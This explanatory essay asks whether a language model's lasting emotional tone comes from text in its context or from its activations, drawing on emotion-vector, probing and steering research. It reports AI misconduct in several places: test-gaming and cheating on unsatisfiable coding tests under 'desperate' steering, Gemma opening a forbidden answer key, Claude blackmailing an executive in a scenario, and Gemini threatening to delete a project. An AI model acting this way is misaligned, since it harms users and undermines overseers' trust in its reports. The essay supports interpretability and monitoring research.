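# Is a language model's emotional state carried by the text in its context or by its activations?

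## What are the two explanations of a lasting emotional tone?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, sometimes write as if they were frustrated, cheerful or afraid, and the tone can continue after the conversation has moved on from what prompted it. Suppose a coding assistant fails three times to make a program pass its tests, then writes that it is frustrated and that nothing works. The user gives up on the program and politely asks for a short email moving a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant still writes a curt email: "Tuesday is off. Thursday at 3. Confirm."

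One explanation is that the frustration lasts only because emotional text, such as the complaint, remains in the conversation. A language model draws on the whole conversation each time it produces a word, and in the human writing that models train on, text that follows an outburst tends to reflect it. On this view, the state is context-borne. The rival explanation is that the state lasts in the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. On this view, the complaint changed the numbers computed for everything after it, including the polite request, and those numbers keep affecting the output even when the model can no longer access the complaint and no later word expresses the frustration. Such a state would be activation-borne.

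The email is an invented case, but failing assistants do write like this. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes a reply in which Gemini, Google's chatbot, said "I quit" and that it was deleting the whole project. Windows Central reported in August 2025 that Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, blamed an "annoying infinite looping bug". In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) produced the effect on purpose by giving models number puzzles with no solution and rejecting every answer. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google has published, the mean score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model tested outside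 the Gemma and Gemini families.

It is less clear that the frustration spreads to an unrelated task. The nearest measured case comes from *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers also rejected Gemma's answers over several turns and then asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Frustration in the replies built up turn by turn and fell to near zero in the answer about the refrigerator. However, Gemma's negative score on a mood questionnaire designed for people stayed raised after that question. Either explanation can account for this, because the full history of rejections was still in the model's context when it answered the questionnaire.

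### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the set of tokens the model can use when it produces the next one. In the coding example, it includes the failed attempts, the complaint, the request for an email and the part of the email the assistant has already written.

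The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers (62 of them in Gemma 3 27B). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes a change and adds it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Only attention moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. At every layer, each position produces query, key and value vectors. The network compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum the values. If the query at some position in the email matches the keys of the complaint well, the complaint's values enter the residual stream there with a large weight.

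Since a token can attend only to itself and to what came before it, its keys and values stay the same however long the conversation grows. The software therefore stores these vectors, called the cached states, in the KV cache. When the assistant writes the email, the new tokens attend to the complaint's cached keys and values, and the network does not process the complaint again. This is what "reading the text again" means, so a state carried by the context also works through activations. The two explanations differ over which activations sustain the tone, those at the complaint or those at the neutral text after it.

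The network converts the last layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from these probabilities and appends it to the context, where it becomes the input for the next round. A single curt word, perhaps drawn by chance, then makes further curt words more likely. The network passes only the tokens and their cached states from one round to the next, so it has no separate store for a mood.

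In the model, the complaint can influence a new word of the email along three paths. Here, "source passage" means the complaint, and "later text" means everything between the complaint and the new word.

- On the re-reading path, the new token attends directly to the cached states of the source passage.
- On the retained-state path, it attends to the cached states of the later text, such as the request about the meeting. The network computed these while the complaint was visible, and they may hold a trace of it.
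- On the wording path, the complaint has already changed the words of the later text. The email has opened with "Tuesday is off" and no greeting, and a curt opening invites a curt ending.

According to the context-borne explanation, the frustration lasts only through the re-reading path and, where the later words are themselves emotional, the wording path. According to the activation-borne explanation, the retained-state path must be able to carry the frustration alone. How much cached states can hold beyond what the text already determines is a separate question. All three paths are open in an ordinary conversation, so a curt email by itself doesn't favour either explanation.

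### Emotion vectors, probes and steering

To find frustration in a model's activations, we need to know how it is represented there. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, worked this out for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then recorded the residual stream as the model processed each story, and averaged it over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average across all emotions from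 the average for each emotion to get its emotion vector, a direction in activation space. Finally, they removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these had little to do with emotion.

A probe uses such a vector to measure how far the activation at a given token points along, for example, the "desperate" direction. The readings respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" reading rose as the dose became dangerous, and the "calm" reading fell. They also ran the probe over a transcript that closely resembles the coding example, in which the model had to write a function that summed a list within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" reading started low, rose as attempts failed, climbed further as the model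 turned to a shortcut that would pass the tests without doing the job properly, and dropped once the tests passed.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that an accurate probe shows only that the residual stream contains information about emotion. Whether changing the activations along the probe's direction would change the text remains open. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the emotion vectors may instead track the model's representation of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are or whether an action can be undone. That representation would correlate with emotion because people describe such situations in emotional language. A high "desperate" reading during the email might then mean only that the network still represents an unsolved task.

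Steering addresses the first caution by intervening on the activations. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to them and observes how the output changes. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses additions of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the activation's size. Sofroniew and colleagues added 50% of the typical activation size when they tested which activities the model prefers, and at most 10% when they tested for cheating and other misconduct. Across seven coding tasks with unsatisfiable tests, moving from −10% to +10% along the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that the vectors play a causal role in that model, but the result may not carry over to others. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, its rate of misbehaviour fell by 4.0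 percentage points, about as much as under a random vector of the same size. They used small perturbations and regard the result as weak evidence against a causal role.

The question about the email also arises in steering research. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the beginning of a reply, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the effect of steering every token. The paper suggests that the effect could persist through a lasting latent state in the network or through the generated tokens, which become context for what follows, but it leaves open which explanation is right. Steering also allows cleaner experiments, because a researcher can keep every word the same and change only the cached states, as Berg and Kaiser (2026) do in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*.

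Describing the coding assistant as "frustrated" refers only to a functional emotion, and none of this vocabulary implies that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotions" as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion" that are caused by abstract internal representations of emotion concepts. Angry words produced without such a representation would not qualify, and neither would a representation of anger that never affected what the model did. The researchers state that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. They suggest one difference that is relevant to the curt email. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas a model's steady tone may come from calling up similar emotion concepts afresh at each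 token, perhaps by attending to earlier text. They offer this context-borne explanation as a possibility and add that their probes could have missed a persistent state.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Suppose the user notices the curt email and wants the assistant back to normal. Opening a new conversation works on either explanation, because it removes both the complaint and the cached states, and the old conversation has not changed the network's weights. (The exception is a product that copies notes from old conversations into new ones, and those notes are text.) Editing the current conversation is less simple. If the frustration is context-borne, it is enough to remove the complaint and any later words that took on its tone. If it is activation-borne, the result depends on what the software does with the cache. Software that deletes the complaint and reprocesses the remaining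 text replaces every later cached state, along with any trace of the complaint those states held. Software that discards only the complaint's own keys and values, as some systems do to save memory in long conversations, leaves the cached states of the later text unchanged. The user could see the same edited conversation in both cases, even though the cached states differ.

The answer also affects how far readers can trust a transcript, since companies and researchers check models largely by reading what they write. If an emotional state is context-borne, the text that sustains it is somewhere in the transcript, though perhaps many pages back. An activation-borne state could persist even when the text gives a reader no reason to suspect it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues,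 proposes tracking emotion vectors during training and use as an early warning of misconduct. It cites runs in which steering towards "desperate" increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed. Those runs show that activations can drive behaviour without any sign in the prose. But the researchers induced the desperation by steering and kept steering, so the runs do not establish whether three failed tests would leave a similar state in the activations.

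Jhaveri and colleagues report a case without steering. Gemma broke rules in 65% of trials after seven rejections, against 49% after seven neutral replies, and almost all of the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told to leave alone. Probe readings for frustration and desperation, taken on the reply just before each opportunity to break a rule, helped to predict which trials would include a violation, even after the researchers allowed for the number of rejections, but the judge's score for how frustrated that reply sounded did not. However, the rejections stayed in the context throughout, and Gemma could attend to them at every token, so the context may still have carried the hidden frustration.

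## Can activations carry anything that the text does not determine?

In a standard transformer, the tokens determine every cached state, apart from small rounding differences, as long as the weights stay fixed and nobody intervenes on the activations. Two copies of the coding assistant with identical transcripts therefore cannot be in different states, one frustrated and the other not. This means we cannot decide between the two explanations by looking for something in the activations that the text does not account for. Any state carried by the activations must be produced by the text, and it is not obvious in what sense such a state could still be independent of the text.

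### The cache as an exact internal state

*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model, the keys and values at any position are a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position. The network looks up a starting vector for each token, and every later step applies a fixed formula with no random element. The cache therefore holds no information beyond what is in the tokens, though in a form the network has learned to use.

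Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, puts the result in the form that control engineers use for a system with memory. Let Xₙ be all the keys and values, across every layer, after n tokens, and let w be the next token. Then

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

z = η(Xₙ, w)

Here φ updates the cache and η produces z, a score for every token in the vocabulary. The weights fix both functions. The equations hold because a new token never alters the earlier keys and values. The network computes the new token's vector at each layer using only the stored keys and values and that token's vector from the layer below. Updating the cache therefore only adds the new token's keys and values to the end.

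Applying φ once per token, starting from an empty cache, produces the whole cache. If the software discarded the coding assistant's cache and reprocessed the same transcript, it would recreate the old states, including any trace of the complaint in the states for the polite request.

Neither equation contains any randomness. It enters afterwards, when the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token:

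probability of token v = exp(zᵥ/τ) / sum over all tokens u of exp(zᵤ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how often the software samples a token other than the top-scoring one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes generation as a controlled Markov process, in which the cache is the state, the sampled token is the action, and the transition to the next state is deterministic. Two runs from the same conversation can therefore produce a curt email and a courteous one, but they can diverge only by sampling different tokens, which appear in the transcript. If the software always takes the top-scoring token, the conversation up to the request determines the entire email.

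"The text" must mean every token the model has processed, which is often more than the user sees. According to Qwen, which developed the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the reasoning from all earlier turns stays in the context by default. A frustrated passage there could make the email's tone sour even if every visible reply had been polite. The text can also include tokens that have left the context window. Pakniyat treats a full window as if the software dropped the oldest tokens and evaluated the rest afresh, so that only the remaining text matters. But software that discards only the old keys and values keeps later ones that the network computed from the discarded text, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) reports that some models can still use information from that text. The model's states are still a function of the tokens, but that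 includes tokens no longer in the window.

### How exact the result is on real hardware

Cached and fresh computation give identical results in exact arithmetic, but they can differ on the chips that run language models, contrary to Pakniyat's description of them as identical at the level of bits. Chips store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and processing a transcript in one pass adds numbers in a different order from processing it token by token. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had three open models solve school mathematics problems with and without a cache. The two methods produced different text in every case in a 16-bit number format, even when the model always took the top-scoring token, but no token changed in a 32-bit format.

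*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) tested what happens when a model processes identical tokens again. Lorup stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through its reasoning on 200 science questions and let it continue either from the original cache or from one rebuilt in a single pass. With 16-bit numbers, the two continuations diverged on 166 of the 200 questions, typically after about 88 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, none diverged. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time, as in ordinary generation, reproduced the original exactly in all 12 cases tested. Lorup also swapped complete caches between 16-bit runs that had diverged. All 24 pairs of continuations followed the cache they received, as did all 43 pairs from a later version of the model.

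Strictly speaking, those caches did carry something that the tokens alone did not determine, and it changed what the model wrote. But it was rounding error, which depends on the order of the arithmetic and has no evident connection with the meaning of any passage. It also hardly affected the overall score, with 93 questions right from the original caches and 95 from the rebuilt ones. (Chodavarapu and Xu did find higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions, so the errors need not always cancel out.) In the coding example, reprocessing an edited conversation might change the email just because the software did the arithmetic in a different order. A fair comparison would reprocess the unedited conversation in the same way.

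### Three meanings of "independent of the text"

In a standard transformer, the text determines the activations, apart from rounding differences, so the same tokens cannot accompany different emotional states. In this sense, the model's frustration is not independent of the text. A researcher can change this by intervening on the activations. In the steering experiments of Sofroniew and colleagues, the activations depended on an added "desperate" vector as well as on the tokens, which is how composed prose could accompany a desperate state.

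The claim could also mean that the frustration no longer depends on access to the complaint. Someone who adds up a column of figures can put the column away and keep the total. Similarly, the network might compute something from the complaint while it is visible and store the result at later positions. This is compatible with the text determining the activations, because a function of the whole history can be computed early and used later.

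Finally, the claim could mean that a person reading the transcript would not detect the frustration. This could be true even if the text determines the activations. The phrase "the ten-thousandth prime number" determines 104,729, but hardly anyone who reads it would know that number. Similarly, the model computes its cached state from the transcript using billions of weights, so the transcript may determine a state that no reader would guess. Since the complaint itself is plainly emotional, this possibility matters most for what the model does long afterwards, or when the reader has only the later text.

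Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at their last token, which means that the activations also determine the text. If two conversations end in the same polite request, but one contains the complaint and the other has a cheerful remark in its place, the vectors at the last word of the request will almost surely differ. Any change to the earlier text would have this effect, so the difference alone is not evidence of a persistent emotional state.

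The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues treats the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. Because the operations in a typical transformer are smooth in a particular sense (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different vectors, such as one where an attention head attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same vector.

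The theorem guarantees a difference but gives no minimum size, and it assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from internal vectors to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. So the complaint will almost certainly change the activations at the request and the probabilities of the words in the email, though perhaps only slightly. The difference would show lasting frustration only if it were large enough to affect the writing, resembled frustration rather than some other memory of the complaint, and reached the email without the model rereading the complaint.

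Recovering the complaint from the states would not help much either. If an outside algorithm succeeded, that would show the information is present, but the model might never use it when writing an email. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers a whole prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the problem has a single correct answer, which is hard to compute efficiently.

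### The three paths from the complaint to the email

Since the text determines the states, the useful question is how the complaint's influence travels. In the graph below, each arrow means "directly affects".

```
Re-reading path
complaint → its cached states → new word

Retained-state path
complaint → its cached states → cached states of later text → new word

Wording path
complaint → its cached states → words of later text
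          → cached states of later text → new word
```

Suppose the assistant has written "Tuesday is off. Thursday at 3." and could continue with either "Confirm." or "Would that suit you?" On the re-reading path, the values stored at "nothing works" directly raise the score of "Confirm.", and the intervening request does not contribute.

On the retained-state path, the complaint influences the model's output indirectly, through the vector at another word. When the network processed the word "email" in the user's request, it attended to the complaint and added some information from it to the vector at "email". Higher layers then computed that word's keys and values from the altered vector. Now, while choosing how to end the message, the model attends to "email" for the user's instructions and also gets the information from the complaint. That information can be in the keys and values from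 the second layer upwards, but not in the first layer's, because the network computes those before any attention.

On the wording path, the complaint made a curt opening more likely, and "Confirm." fits that opening. Even if the complaint were removed from the cache, the opening would still make a curt ending more likely. This path can also run through the user. If the complaint had led the user to apologise for the trouble, the apology would be part of the later text.

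The cached states of the later text depend on both its words and what was visible when the network processed them. The cached states of "Tuesday is off" may therefore carry both the curtness of the phrase and a trace of the complaint, and examining those states alone will not separate the two.

An experimenter can't distinguish the paths by reading outputs either. The full text determines the probability of "Confirm." whichever path the influence takes, and two networks could in principle assign the same probabilities to every possible email while one relied on re-reading and the other on retained states. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to block one path, for example by preventing attention to the complaint while leaving the later cached states unchanged.

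### Models with a recurrent state

That experiment assumes that the model consults the past only through attention. Some models also, or instead, keep a recurrent state, a block of numbers of fixed size that the network revises at every token. Mamba is one family of such designs, and Gated DeltaNet is another. *SPARE* (2026) gives the Gated DeltaNet update as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The state Sₜ is a matrix, and kₜ and vₜ are the current token's key and value. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives, and βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes. The expression in brackets is the new value minus the value that the faded state already returns for that key, so the layer corrects an old entry instead of piling a new one on top of it. To read the state, the layer multiplies it by a query. Rearranging the equation shows what happens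 to the complaint:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

(I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.) Each later token multiplies the complaint's contribution by αₜ and erases part of whatever overlaps with that token's key. If there were no overlap, about 37% of the contribution would remain after 100 tokens with α always at 0.99, but only about 0.003% with α always at 0.9. So how long such a state could hold a mood depends heavily on values that the network computes as it processes the text.

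The determinism argument still applies to recurrent models, since each state depends only on the previous state and the current token. But a purely recurrent model has no separate cached states for the complaint, so it cannot re-read it. If frustration lasts in such a model and the later words do not express it, the activations must carry it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares recurrent-only models with hybrids that add attention layers reaching back only about 2,000 tokens. In one of those hybrids, attention could not directly reach a complaint 3,000 tokens back, but the recurrent state might still hold information from it.

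Qwen3.8-27B is a different kind of hybrid, in which the attention layers can reach the whole context. Its 64 layers come in 16 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so 48 layers keep a recurrent state and only 16 keep keys and values. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) masked old records in this model by blocking attention to them in those 16 layers, but left the recurrent states unchanged. If the same procedure hid the complaint and the email stayed curt, the curtness could come from the cached states of the later text or from the recurrent states in the other 48 layers, which the model would have updated while processing the complaint.

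A recurrent state can steer what a hybrid does next. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same three-to-one layout, a small dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. They ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions up to the second-to-last token, then copied the recurrent states of three consecutive layers from one run into the other. The receiving run then processed its own last token. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question, although the receiving run's own question was still in the context and in the attention cache. Copying the states of two other blocks of layers had no effect.

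This shows that a recurrent state can override the visible text, at least when a researcher inserts that state. It does not show that such a state preserves anything for long. The prompt repeated the name of the requested entry just before the answer, so the state had to carry the entry's identity across only a couple of tokens. A dictionary entry's identity is also much more specific than a tone. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent experiment with a frustrated donor and a calm recipient.

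### Models that pass hidden vectors forward

After an ordinary transformer processes a token, the only new input to its next step is the token it has just drawn. Qwen3.8-27B draws from about 248,000 possible tokens, so each one carries at most 18 bits of information, whereas the vector the model uses to choose it contains 5,120 numbers. A model could instead feed that vector back as the next input and emit no token. If the computation has no random element, the earlier tokens still determine everything that follows. But the transcript would contain no words from those steps to carry the frustration along the wording path or for a reader to check.

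*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with a persistent state of this general kind, a vector kept apart from the context and updated from one interaction to the next. Something left out of the context can still affect a prediction through the vector. The vector has a fixed size, and how well it retains information depends on the training and on interference from later input. If a coding assistant were built this way, the software could delete the complaint and reprocess the remaining conversation, and the assistant might still write a curt email unless the software also reset the vector. If the updates to the vector involved random draws that never appeared as tokens, identical transcripts could accompany different states, so the text would no longer determine whether the assistant was frustrated.

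## Do emotion representations stay active between emotional passages?

If later activations carried the coding assistant's frustration, a probe might detect it at the neutral words of the user's next request. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such lasting signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mostly found shorter-lived ones. Their emotion vectors, which they call "locally scoped", respond to whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, so the readings change as the text moves on. But earlier emotional text can still shift the readings at neutral words, and a low reading does not prove that the network no longer holds information about an emotion.

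The pattern appears even in the stories the researchers used to make the vectors. Each vector averages the activations across most of every story, so it would have included any signal that stayed active throughout. But when the researchers measured the vectors' activity in the same stories, it was highest at phrases that express the emotion or let a reader infer it, and lower elsewhere.

In longer transcripts, the readings also fall when the subject changes. In one, a user asks for ways to keep young, low-income players engaged with a mobile game that relies on chance-based spending. The "angry" reading stays high while Claude reasons about the harm, drops somewhat as Claude refuses, and is much lower by the time Claude offers other help. In another, Claude plays a company's email assistant and decides to blackmail an executive. The "desperate" reading drops when Claude then answers an email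 praising its work. In both cases, everything that had raised the reading was still in the context window, so emotional text can remain there without keeping an emotion vector active. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Identical words after "hard" and "good"

Sofroniew and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using two messages that differ in one word. In both, a user married for ten years is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and asks what to do. The user says things have been really "hard" lately in one message and really "good" in the other. The researchers compared the "happy" readings at each word and layer.

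At the changed word, the early layers differed most. In the sentence about the party, which is identical in both messages, the early layers hardly differed but the late layers did. The late-layer difference peaked at "throwing", near the start of that sentence, then stayed low until it became large again at the last token before the reply. The researchers conclude that early layers represent the emotional tone of the current word, while later layers combine it with the context. For example, "friends" has the same tone in both messages, but a party means something different after a bad year.

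This result goes further than the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which guarantees only that some difference will remain after different beginnings. Here the difference lies along an emotion vector and is large where the model starts its reply. The wording path cannot explain it, because the later words were the same in both messages, but either of the other two paths could. At "music", the network could attend directly to "hard", or it could attend to "throwing", whose cached states already differed between the messages. The probe measures the combined result and does not show which path produced it. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and the paper calls the late-layer difference "substantial" in one place and low-level in another.

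A variant of the Tylenol test shows that the emotion carried forward doesn't have to be the mood of anyone in the conversation. In this variant, a cheerful user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions at the digit that differed. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading rose in the 8,000-milligram version and was highest just before the reply. Nobody in the conversation had expressed terror, and the reading reflected the network's representation of the situation as dangerous.

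### The token just before the reply

Both comparisons showed a pronounced difference in the emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant", the label that follows the user's message in these tests. The network predicts the first word of the reply at this colon. The colon is the same in every conversation, so any difference in the readings there must come from the context.

The readings might reflect how the user feels or the tone of the reply to come. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. One user complains that Claude's last response was a waste of time, and another is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). An r of 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 that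 they had no linear relationship. The "loving" reading rose at the colon for all eight messages, whatever the user was feeling.

The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. This average correlated with the readings at the colon at r = 0.87, and with the readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message at r = 0.59. A token with no emotional meaning of its own can therefore hold information about the emotional tone of the next 20 tokens.

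The activation-borne explanation requires this correlation, but the correlation is far from enough to establish it. The reply began immediately, so the emotion did not have to persist through a neutral passage. The user's message also remained in context, and many of the replies used emotional words, such as "I'm concerned about this decision". The colon and the reply may match simply because the network worked out the right tone from the same message at both places, rather than because the reply drew on the colon's cached states.

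The result does affect where to measure the coding assistant's frustration. We would learn little from a low reading in the middle of the user's request, since the assistant isn't about to speak. The colon before the email would be a better place to measure, because that is where the network determines how the email begins.

### Emotions that return when someone is mentioned

The network can also retrieve an emotion after its vector is no longer active. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people. For example, if a friend was calm and a brother was nervous, the matching readings were high from the early layers onward at the words "calm" and "nervous". When a later word such as "her" referred back to the friend, the "calm" reading was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while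 the "nervous" reading stayed low.

The brother is still nervous when the text turns to the friend. The network has kept that information somewhere, although the "nervous" vector is inactive, and word order limits where such information can be. In "my friend is calm", the cached states at "friend" come before the word "calm", so they cannot record that she is calm. At "her", the network must get this from "calm" or a later token. The probe readings would look the same whether it attends to "calm" itself (the re-reading path) or to a later comma that has already taken up the information (the retained-state path).

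The ordinary emotion vectors may also fail to capture a character's emotion while someone else is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI, assigned each a random emotion, and derived separate vectors for each party's emotion on each party's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the person or the AI was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results, so these vectors do not seem to be specific to the model's own character.

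In the coding example, the assistant is the other party while the user asks for the email, so the network could represent the assistant's frustration there in a direction that has little overlap with the ordinary "frustrated" vector. A probe that used only the ordinary vector would miss it.

The other-speaker vector for "angry" is closest to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", which suggests that it includes the expected response to anger as well as the anger itself. The similarity is modest, about 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The instructions for the dialogues also required both parties' emotions to be evident in their words, so the experiment shows that the network can represent the other party's emotion when there is emotional text to draw on, but not whether it would do so without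 such text.

### The search for a continuously active state

All of these vectors came from text in which the emotion was evident, so they might respond only when an emotion is expressed and miss a more persistent signal. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a new classifier to identify a character's emotion at every token the character speaks, even where the emotion has no bearing on what the character is saying.

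The researchers generated five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble describing how a character feels. The character might express the emotion naturally, hide it, or leave it unexpressed while discussing a neutral topic, writing a story or discussing other people. Using activations recorded during the character's turns in all five kinds, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier, which scores each of 15 emotions by a weighted sum of the activations. They tested it on a held-out 10% of the data. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

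| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic, emotion unexpressed | 38.6% |
| Writes a story, emotion unexpressed | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people, emotion unexpressed | 82.6% |

At first, this looks like the persistent signal they were looking for. Even in the neutral-topic condition, which is the closest to the curt email, the classifier was right almost six times as often as it would be by chance.

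The researchers still distrusted the classifier. When they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, its responses were very weak overall, and the passages that produced the strongest responses had little discernible emotional content. A classifier that had learned to detect lasting emotion should have responded most strongly to passages about people with strong feelings. The researchers suspect that their classifier had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the generated dialogues that do not carry over to other text.

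The accuracies are also a little odd for a detector of inner emotion. The classifier did worse when characters expressed an emotion openly than when they hid it, and worst by far on neutral topics, where the dialogue probably offered the fewest clues. A model may choose different details when writing for a desperate character than for a calm one, even if the lines express no emotion. The held-back dialogues came from the same instructions as the training dialogues, so they would share any such differences. The preamble also described the character's emotion before the dialogue began, so the network could retrieve that description at any token. Even if the classifier had also worked on natural documents, its success would not have shown that the emotion could last without the preamble's description.

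In the same investigation, the researchers derived a different kind of vector from generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another. In one dialogue, an employee passed over for promotion is desperate about medical bills but calmly tells a colleague that these things work out as they should. The researchers paired each of 15 emotions with the other 14 and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations. A vector derived from the concealed emotions could have been a marker of hidden desperation or anger.

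In natural documents, though, these vectors activated where people deflected an emotion implied by the situation, for instance by saying "I am not angry". Steering along them usually made a character deny the emotion. When users expressed dissatisfaction with Claude, it answered calmly, and the anger-deflection vector became more active during the reply while the ordinary anger vector did not. The researchers therefore interpret the vectors as representing the avoidance of an emotion rather than an emotion the character has internalised. They could not explain why the vectors also activated on some strongly positive prompts. If the coding assistant wrote "No problem at all" after three failures, a deflection vector might well activate at those words, but this would not show that the frustration had been active in between.

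Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of the Assistant having "an emotional state that is instantiated in persistent neural activity". They leave open two ways a particular character could have a lasting emotional state. The network might encode it nonlinearly, so that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal it. Or it might hold the state implicitly in the keys and values of the context, where attention can recall it when needed. They add that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of a transformer, which can look up earlier information when it matters. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), an outside assessment of their study, applies a biological standard and objects that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things.

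Storage in keys and values is compatible with both explanations of the curt email, since the keys and values could be those of the complaint or those of the polite request. But a token's keys and values come from its own vector, so any frustration in the cached states of "email" must also be present in some form in the vector at "email", where a suitable probe could in principle find it. Failing to find an emotion at neutral words is therefore some evidence against the retained-state path, but not against the re-reading path. The evidence is weak because the researchers took most of their readings at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and searched only for particular kinds of signal, and the party messages did show a small difference at neutral words.

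### How long a user's emotion stays readable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tracked emotion over longer stretches of text in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. They gave the models Reddit-style messages that another model had labelled as angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, sad, surprised or neutral, and had them generate replies of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to identify the emotion of the user's message from the activations at a single token of the reply. The probe also received the token's position, so it could use different signs early and late in a reply. They tested it at positions from 0 to 400.

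The user's emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens, but with declining accuracy. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster. Disgust also faded much faster than anger, although the models represent the two similarly. Zhang and Zhong suggest that a professionally trained assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone with an upset user, but acknowledges good news briefly and moves on. They present the decline as smoothed curves and do not estimate its rate.

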